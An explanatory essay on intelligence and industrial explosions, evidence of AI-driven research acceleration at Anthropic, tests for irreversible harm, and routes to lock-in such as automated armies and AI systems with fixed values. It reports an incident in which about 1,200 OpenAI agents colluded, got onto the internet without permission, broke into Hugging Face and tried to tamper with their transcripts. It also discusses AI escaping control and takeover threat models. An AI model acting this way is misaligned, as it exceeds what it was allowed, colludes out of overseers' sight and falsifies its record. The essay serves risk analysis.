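# Irreversible harm and resource depletion from rapid AI progress, and how to judge risks that cannot be undone

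## What an intelligence explosion is and what harm it is said to do

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, introduced the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a machine better than itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

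An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion. Production would grow rapidly and keep growing once AI and robots could build more factories and robots without human labour. Some people fear that the two explosions together would change the world faster than governments, courts and companies can respond, and that some of the damage would be permanent.

Writers disagree about how fast an "explosion" has to be. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mean an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some of them are helping to build the technology they warn about. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the word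 for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. The looser meaning of "explosion" matters more for policy, because institutions could fall too far behind to catch up long before capabilities approached infinity.

### The research loop

Thousands of people work on AI research at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could replace them. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one benchmark models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a researcher a full working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run some 20 million automated researchers, with a tenfold margin of error in either direction. The estimate assumes expert-level systems that cost no more to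 run than today's, and no such systems exist yet.

A huge workforce does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard way to set the two forces against each other is an equation from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the research effort that goes into improving it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

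Here $\lambda$ measures how much added effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort $E$ rises in proportion to the software level $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if it is below 1, the growth rate falls even when AI has replaced every human researcher.

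Central estimates of $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

That result is startling, but the evidence for it is weak. The 90% interval for $r$ extends below 1 in two of the three subfields, and as low as 0.38 in one of them. The data also come from years when developers were buying far more chips each year, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the true $r$ lower. The true $r$ could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

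### Limits on the loop

The equation leaves out hardware. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and if those experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data imply that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to. Cunningham and colleagues give a toy case that shows how the loop could stall. Suppose capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is the amount of computation spent on training. Better algorithms then help only until $A$ catches up with $T$, after which capability stays at $T^2$ until somebody builds more data centres. Real algorithms behave somewhat like this, since many of the big gains of the past appeared mainly at large scale.

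Tasks that resist automation also slow progress. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one, the total computing required never drops below what the other process needs, however efficient the first becomes. Progress therefore speeds up and then stalls. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

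Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it much. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though it is unclear how much this can achieve. Data could also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where checking an answer means growing something in a laboratory.

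### Whether an explosion is under way

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most about its own automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with humans supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and the share reflects who does the work, not how fast it advances. In September, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace.

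AI systems have a mixed record on whole research projects. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, workshop review can be laxer than the main conference's, and current systems still need human help. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to finish.

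Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop had become self-sustaining, which they say requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the growth of software efficiency relative to research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The second is the response of capability to software efficiency, which they put at 6.5. They measure capability on an exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The third is how much more research gets done for each extra point on that index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

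One estimate of the loop's strength starts from a claim by Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a gain of 9% a point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even with such generous inputs the loop was still short of the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return appears to be rising.

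Newer figures came out in November, after staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

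Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two doubts that METR itself has about the doubling: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analyzed, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR rightly treats those polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort and one person's speed doesn't show how fast the whole company works.

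The larger difficulty is that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a decent reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's word. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

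Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace for which AI is plausibly responsible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. This is a close call, since the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval starts at 1.5. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

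Doubling the pace of research fits two years of progress into one, whereas an explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, would fit years of progress into months. AI can also double the pace once, as a very good tool might, without each gain producing a larger one. At the end of 2026, the evidence best supports a real acceleration, probably large and probably due to AI, at the one company that let outsiders look. It is not yet an explosion, and most of the data that would show whether one is starting are redacted.

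### From software to factories

Progress would accelerate first in software because a developer can use an improved system almost immediately, while new chips require factories and take years. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, the last of which involves heavy industry. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a later stage in which automated AI researchers turn to other fields and solve robotics within years, leading to an industrial explosion.

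*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, from a tenfold gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold growth in chips. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's growth barely affects the total while its share is tiny, but once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, though unevenly spread, with mathematics advancing quickly and slow experiments holding back drug development.

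This is a weaker link than the research loop. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that the wider economy pays for, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. The distinction is crucial for depletion because an explosion confined to software would need data centres and electricity but would not by itself multiply the number of mines.

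### "Unmanaged", and the harms people expect

An intelligence explosion is unmanaged if it runs with no agreed pace, no effective oversight and no settled way of allocating the gains. Much of this is true in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A speed limit, which would cap how fast capabilities may grow in a given period, is still a proposal. The reporting rules now in force either poorly cover AI research inside companies or fail to specify what companies must report, and METR examined Anthropic by invitation. On allocating the gains, MacAskill and Moorhouse list a legal framework for property in space among the things people should start designing now.

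The permanent harms that people claim are these:

- Humans could lose control of AI systems that build their own successors, pass flawed goals on to them and escape the computers meant to contain them.
- Whoever commands the most capable systems could seize power that no court, parliament, rival company or foreign state is able to check.
- AI systems beyond human control could, at the extreme, drive humanity extinct.
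- Industry that expands without human labour could use up the accessible minerals and fuels of the Earth, or ruin its ecosystems, before anyone had decided how much to leave.
- The first to reach the resources of space cheaply could claim them and keep them for good.

Support for these harms is uneven. Chan and colleagues argue for the dangers to control, to checks on power and to human survival, and they can point to an actual case for the first. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is good evidence that systems can escape, but it provides little evidence about whether people could regain control of them. The concern about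 a race for space comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Chan and colleagues do not discuss depletion on Earth, which is an inference from the industrial explosion, so every doubt about the step from software to factories applies to it too.

Concern among researchers is widespread but hard to measure. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for work on this subject, so the proportion who were concerned cannot be generalised to the whole field.

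The same acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so delay has a downside. Some of these writers also make a weaker claim than permanence. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, write of decisions that are hard to reverse. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, does describe AI systems that "irreversibly escape human control". Extinction is irreversible by definition, but it takes a separate argument to show why speed would make the other four harms permanent.

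## Testing whether a harm can be undone

In one sense every event is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. A five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska is irreversible in the same way, because nobody will have the oil in the years when it would have flowed. This sense of the word can't help anyone choose between drilling and waiting, because it applies to both.

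A test for irreversibility can just as easily be so strict that no harm meets it. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that even the melting of the Greenland ice sheet is reversible given unlimited time and resources. A useful test has to fall between this extreme and the opposite one, where every harm counts as irreversible.

Scientists often call a change "irreversible" without defining the word. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which the idea mattered to the research. About three quarters of those 91 gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the word in passing, and 38% of those contained a warning. Scientists evidently use "irreversible" both to describe a change and to warn about it, and readers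 have to work out which is meant.

### The senses in use

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility". For each sense, he asks what kind of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. The term is neutral here and applies to practically everything that happens to objects of ordinary size, from striking a match to burning down a forest. In medicine, kidney failure is irreversible if the kidneys will not work again, which is plainly bad for the patient. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor can't get the money back. Sunstein's examples include advertising and office equipment, which sells for much less than it cost. A bank deposit is reversible because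 the depositor can withdraw the money.

In the strongest sense, a harm is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is physically impossible, as when the last speaker of a language dies. People claim this more often than it is true. Sunstein notes that even lost forests can grow back with help.

More often, people could restore the earlier state, but doing so would take too much money or time, or sacrifice too much of value. Reversibility is then a matter of degree. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. Some systems move along this scale abruptly. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, in a definition collected by Buhr and colleagues, calls a change irreversible if removing its cause doesn't bring the old state back and recovery takes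 a larger push in the opposite direction. He adds that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice.

Restoring everything a thing did may also not restore what people valued in it. Verbruggen distinguishes a thing's "strict identity" from its functional performance, and how replaceable the thing is depends on which of these people care about. If the Eiffel Tower collapsed, Paris could build another that looked the same and sold as many tickets, but anyone who cared about the original would still have lost it. Compensating for a loss is also different from replacing what was lost. In an example Pols and Romijn borrow, a loaf of bread might make up for the loss of a glass of water, but it is no substitute for the water if you are thirsty.

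### A lost option or an irreplaceable thing

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two things in mind. One is the loss of an option. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest. Officials who don't yet know what the forest is worth can let the loggers in later, but they can't put the forest back once it is cleared. It is therefore worth giving something up to wait, and economists call the expected gain from keeping such a choice open quasi-option value.

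The other is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger do not feel that they have lost a sum of money, however large. Sunstein says that such goods are incommensurable, which means that people do not value them on the same scale as money or as one another. He adds that they are not infinitely valuable. People will pay to protect an endangered species, but only up to a point. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein also counts losses that can be only partly remedied, and losses for which outsiders can never know whether the remedy is enough.

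The two ideas often apply to the same loss, but either can apply alone. A company that sinks its money into a factory gives up an option without losing anything unique. A village that agrees to let a reservoir flood its ancestors' graves loses something unique, even if nothing it learns later would change its mind. Sunstein concludes that people should pay a premium to keep an option, with the size depending on the details. He offers no particular rule for irreplaceable things, only the advice that anyone who puts a price on one should understand what they are pricing.

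### Permanence and existential catastrophe

The broadest claims of irreversible harm concern the whole human future. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true.

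Permanence multiplies the stakes because the loss goes on for as long as there would have been people to suffer from it or miss out. Bostrom offers a deliberately cautious estimate of how many that is. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then the number of future lives is

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{people} \times 10^{9}\ \text{years}}{10^{2}\ \text{years per life}} = 10^{16}$$

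That is more than a million for every person alive today. If humanity recovers from a disaster within a century, the loss is a tiny fraction of this, however terrible the disaster is to live through.

The result of the multiplication depends on the claim that nobody will ever recover. Suppose a brutal world government takes power and has a chance $p$ of falling in any given year, so that it lasts $1/p$ years on average. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the expected duration is a thousand years, which is appalling but only a millionth of the billion years in Bostrom's sum. Assigning even a 1% probability to a government that can never fall raises the expected duration to ten million years. The size of the stakes therefore depends almost entirely on the probability one assigns to exact permanence, and there is no historical record to settle what that probability should be. People who discount distant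 lives, or who doubt that it is a loss if possible people never exist, reject the multiplication even if the harm is permanent.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Potential here means all the futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented. This set of futures can only shrink, so any loss of potential is permanent by definition. Ord counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, but someone still has to show that a given collapse or dystopia is unrecoverable.

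### Five questions to ask

Pols and Romijn have the most practical definition, because they make irreversibility relative to somebody. A change is irreversible for a party if the effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, if the party can't undo them and can't acquire the means to, and if the change destroys something the party has good reason to think irreplaceable. The creation of something that has no equivalent, such as nuclear waste, can count too. The definition can be turned into a procedure of five questions, the last of which draws on what Pols and Romijn say about resilience:

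1. What state is gone?
2. Who could restore it?
3. At what cost?
4. Within what time?
5. Does the ability to restore it survive the harm?

Whether a harm counts as reversible depends on how people describe the lost state and what they compare the result with. Sunstein points out that any act is irreversible if the description is narrow enough. A broken refrigerator is gone forever if the loss is that particular refrigerator, but a shop can replace it the same day if the loss is a means of keeping food cold. Schwinger and colleagues, whom Buhr and colleagues cite, compare the climate after carbon removal with the climate the same total emissions would have produced without an overshoot. By that standard, the damage can count as reversed even if the world is still much warmer than it used to be.

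Whether a harm is local or universal depends on who could restore the earlier state. Pols and Romijn give the example of a law against gay people, which the government could repeal but the community it targets can't. They also mention Tanzania's 99-year leases of land to foreign investors. The country will get the land back, but the farmers who used it will be dead by then. A harm can therefore be irreversible for its victims even if someone else could easily undo it, and the people who could undo it may not want to.

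Cost raises a similar problem, because people who say they can't afford to reverse a harm often mean they won't pay to. Rich countries can clean up pollution that poor ones have to live with. It is more honest to state what reversal would cost and who would bear that cost before calling it prohibitive.

The time limit is also a choice. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political time horizon" of less than a century and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also give two definitions of irreversible change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The older one calls a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did. The newer one compares recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. Suppose a fleet ruins a fishery in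 one year and the fish return in twenty. Read literally, the older definition counts this as irreversible because the damage was quick, while the newer one counts it as reversible for anyone who thinks in centuries. The newer definition is better for judging a fast-moving technology, since the older one would count almost any sudden harm as irreversible. Both leave out repair by people, which the test has to include.

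Waiting for a harm to pass is also different from reversing it. Pugh, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, imagines someone in bed with a cold whose friend comforts them by saying the effects are entirely reversible. The effects will pass with time, but the patient could fairly object that no one can reverse them now.

The fifth question is the most important for rapid AI progress. Most damage leaves people able to repair it, but some destroys the money, knowledge or institutions needed for repair. Pols and Romijn observe that a community weakened this way recovers less well from the next harm, which weakens it further. People can also lose the will to reverse something while they still have the means. Sunstein cites Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who warned that officials are less likely to tear down a project once they have built it.

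The table applies the questions to six cases. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Harm | What is gone | Who could restore it | At what cost | Within what time | Does the ability survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct species | A lineage and its role in the ecosystem | Nobody can restore the lineage; another species might fill the role | No price buys back the lineage | Never for the lineage; perhaps decades for the role | No, because breeding requires living members |
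| Burnt oil | A dense fuel that was cheap to extract | Chemists, who can make similar fuel from carbon dioxide and hydrogen | More energy than the fuel gives back | Quickly in a plant; millions of years underground | Yes, while other energy is plentiful |
| Copper built into machines | Metal that was free for other uses | Recyclers | Collecting, dismantling and refining | Often decades, when the machines wear out | Yes, while industry keeps working |
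| Published model weights | The developer's control over who runs the model | Nobody, once strangers hold copies | Finding and deleting every copy | No known limit | No, because publication gives the control away |
| Entrenched regime | People's power to replace their rulers | Citizens, defecting officials or foreign states | Anything from negotiation to war | Years, generations or possibly never | Uncertain, because the regime tries to destroy it |
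| Human death | A person | Doctors, for a short time after the heart stops | Emergency care at first; later no price is enough | Usually minutes | No, once the brain has decayed |

Copper depletion is the least permanent of the six. Building copper into machines moves the metal and ties it up, but the atoms remain, and anyone willing to pay for sorting can recover them. Burning oil does two kinds of harm. It uses up fuel, whose function people can replace by using energy from other sources, and it releases carbon dioxide. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so an assessor who considered only the fuel would miss the more lasting harm.

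Nobody can recall published weights, but publication is harmful only if the model can do something dangerous, and that danger may fade as defences improve. The harm would then be like Pugh's cold, which nobody can reverse but which passes. If someone uses the model to kill people before the defences arrive, however, those deaths are permanent. The test therefore needs to consider the act of publishing and its consequences separately.

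Philosophers of medicine disagree about irreversibility even in the case of death, which looks like the clearest example. Cole (1992), in *The reversibility of death*, argues that medical definitions requiring an "irreversible" loss of function are ambiguous, and that irreversibility is not part of the ordinary concept of death. *The Irreversibility of Death* (1993), a reply to Cole, discusses a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center protocol under which doctors could declare a patient dead while resuscitation was still medically possible. The reply argues that such a death can be called irreversible because the word is an ethical term in this context. *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death* summarises the philosopher John Lizza's view that irreversibility depends on the state of the body, on outside factors such as the available technology, and on the decisions of individuals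 and society. If even death is partly a matter of equipment and decisions, anyone who claims that some regime or technology is irreversible should say which equipment and whose decisions they are assuming.

### Whether irreversibility adds anything to severity

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that irreversibility is only one of the things that make a harm severe, an objection Sunstein takes seriously. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because death is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but people don't take special precautions against it. If an assessor has already counted the full size and duration of a harm, adding a penalty for permanence counts the same loss twice.

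An estimate of severity is enough to judge harms that people fully understand, but not harms they might be mistaken about. Two projects may look equally damaging on today's evidence, even though people could stop and repair only one of them. If both turn out to be ten times worse than expected, people can still correct their mistake with that one, but an estimate based on today's best guess gives both projects the same score. Sunstein quotes Fisher's conditions for giving extra value to the reversible choice: the costs and benefits are uncertain, people can expect to learn more with time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. A thorough assessor could include every later chance to change course in the estimate of severity, which would then already account for reversibility. But that requires a forecast of what people will learn and how they will respond, which an ordinary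 estimate of damage leaves out.

But the ability to change course is not always worth having. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and Sunstein points out that constitutions are also meant to limit flexibility. A safeguard may be worth more if the next government can't switch it off.

Both options in a decision often involve irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means spending money on equipment, which can't be fully recovered, and it may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks. Pols and Romijn imagine the last tigers about to kill the last antelopes, when the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. A species disappears either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Slowing AI can also cause permanent losses. If faster research would have produced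 a cure in time, the patients who die waiting for it are one such loss, so the five questions apply to delaying a technology as much as to the technology itself.

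## How rapid AI progress could remove the chance to correct mistakes

People make mistakes with new technology at any speed, and they usually get to fix them. Governments allowed lead in petrol for decades and then banned it. Anyone who claims that rapid AI progress would do permanent damage has to explain what would stop people from correcting it in the same way. The usual explanation goes like this:

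1. AI makes technological progress much faster than it is today.
2. Consequential choices therefore arrive in quick succession.
3. Institutions go on deciding at roughly their old pace.
4. Some of the choices fix who is able to choose later.
5. Errors that people would once have corrected therefore become permanent.

Rapid AI progress and slow institutions explain only why people would make more mistakes and take longer to correct them. A mistake becomes permanent when it removes people's ability to reverse it, so the argument depends most on premise 4. Chan and colleagues don't set out these steps, but they describe three classes of risk that fit the steps well: capabilities could outgrow society's ability to adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode.

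### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse support premise 1 by asking how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. A tenfold increase wouldn't be enough, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A standard growth model that includes both effects gives a required increase of about 600-fold over the decade, or close to a doubling every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that can't keep up with the thinking.

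They then project how much effort AI could supply, starting from the point at which AI systems do as much research as all human researchers together. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer build larger training runs, but software efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available for running models doubles every year. Over ten years, that gives

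$$(2.5 \times 2)^{10} = 5^{10} \approx 10^{7}$$

In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up the improvement of its own software, and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about $10^{14}$-fold over the decade. The paper is inconsistent about the low case, which is ten million-fold in its table but ten billion-fold in a later sentence. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times the requirement.

The conservative scenario assumes that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training runs stop growing, which is optimistic because past gains often depended on scale. If efficiency stood still and computing power doubled every year, research effort would grow about 1,000-fold over the decade, enough to meet the 600-fold requirement but only a tenth of the 10,000-fold one. Reaching 10,000-fold would require AI's research effort to grow about 2.5-fold a year for ten years after it matches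 the human total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, which seems defensible but uncertain.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025. The participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and some people in the field see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The workshop report still concludes that the possibility of acceleration justifies preparing now.

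### Fast choices and slow institutions

The danger comes from some things speeding up while others don't. If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. The mismatch would be the same if technology moved at its normal speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

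MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it would significantly affect how well life goes, now and in the future. Their examples include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, the legal rights of digital beings, control of automated armies and claims to resources in space. Some of these may never arise, but the argument holds if just a few arrive close together.

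However, a century's worth of progress, as they measure it, might not bring a century's worth of hard choices. They average progress across fields, and mathematicians can prove a thousand theorems without governments having to decide anything. The number of consequential choices depends on which fields speed up, which nobody can forecast well.

There is better evidence that institutions would be slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians serve for fixed terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models. If a regulator needs five years to notice and correct a mistake, a tenfold acceleration would fit fifty years' worth of technological change into that time.

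Slow responses do the most damage where harm spreads faster than the remedy. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they could keep pace with each other, although organisations might still be slow to install fixes.

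Institutions can also speed up. When they are frightened enough, governments pass emergency laws within days, and AI advisers could help officials understand a new problem quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers might help significantly but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. Governments also usually make quick decisions by leaving out the legislatures, courts and public consultations that take time, so a state that kept up with AI this way could leave fewer people able to object to its mistakes.

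### Choices that fix who can choose later

Most definitions of lock-in refer to a state that nobody can leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects that this excludes the most worrying case, a dictator who could change course at any time but never wants to. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. The difference between the definitions doesn't matter to the dictator's subjects, who can't change the arrangement either way.

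MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways advanced AI could produce lock-in, including through an automated army. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order or change sides. If a ruler replaced them with AI systems and robots that always obeyed, nobody would be left to defect. Automation could also make it easier to seize power, because a hacker or an insider who planted secret instructions in the software might take control of the whole force at once.

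A second mechanism is AI with fixed values. Human supporters waver, grow old and die, whereas a developer can copy an AI system exactly and store it. MacAskill explains how a dominant state could use this to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the system authority over the army and the police, whose robots must obey the constitution too.
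3. Store copies in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the working systems have drifted from it.

He compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

States could also deliberately make irreversible commitments. Two countries could place their automated forces under a treaty that AI systems enforce, so that neither could leave even if both came to regret signing. Some treaties of this kind would be worth having because they would prevent wars.

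MacAskill thinks later technology could also remove death and disagreement as limits on a ruler's power. Rulers might live indefinitely, either through medicine or as digital copies. They might also be able to choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that future citizens would approve of the regime and it would have little need to watch them.

None of these mechanisms exists yet, and all of them require AI that does what its owner intends for a very long time. Developers can't currently guarantee that for even a few days, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If AI can't be made that reliable, a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would fail, but the public would be exposed to AI systems that nobody controls. People could lose the power to correct mistakes in either case, but assessors shouldn't add the two dangers together as if both could be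 at their worst in the same world.

Chan and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone planning it. As AI takes over more of the research, human researchers have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is one expert's judgement, but it is notable because he had long expected AI to develop relatively gradually and to be made safe.

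Power could also shift because one country or company gets too far ahead. Chan and colleagues observe that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. Explosive AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. But they note that those checks could survive if AI spreads to competitors, and they cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. That delay is reassuring at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, it would equal more than three years of current progress.

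### Whether fast change prevents lock-in

One objection is that faster technological change should topple rulers sooner. Empires, religions and constitutions that once looked permanent have fallen or changed beyond recognition, often because of new technology.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in a single slot. He thinks the main causes of political change could end. These are the deaths of rulers, successors with different values, inventions that upset the economy, and invasions by rivals. Longer lives and AI with fixed values would remove the first two. Inventions would become rarer as people ran out of things to discover, and a world government, or weapons that favoured the defender, would end the threat from rivals.

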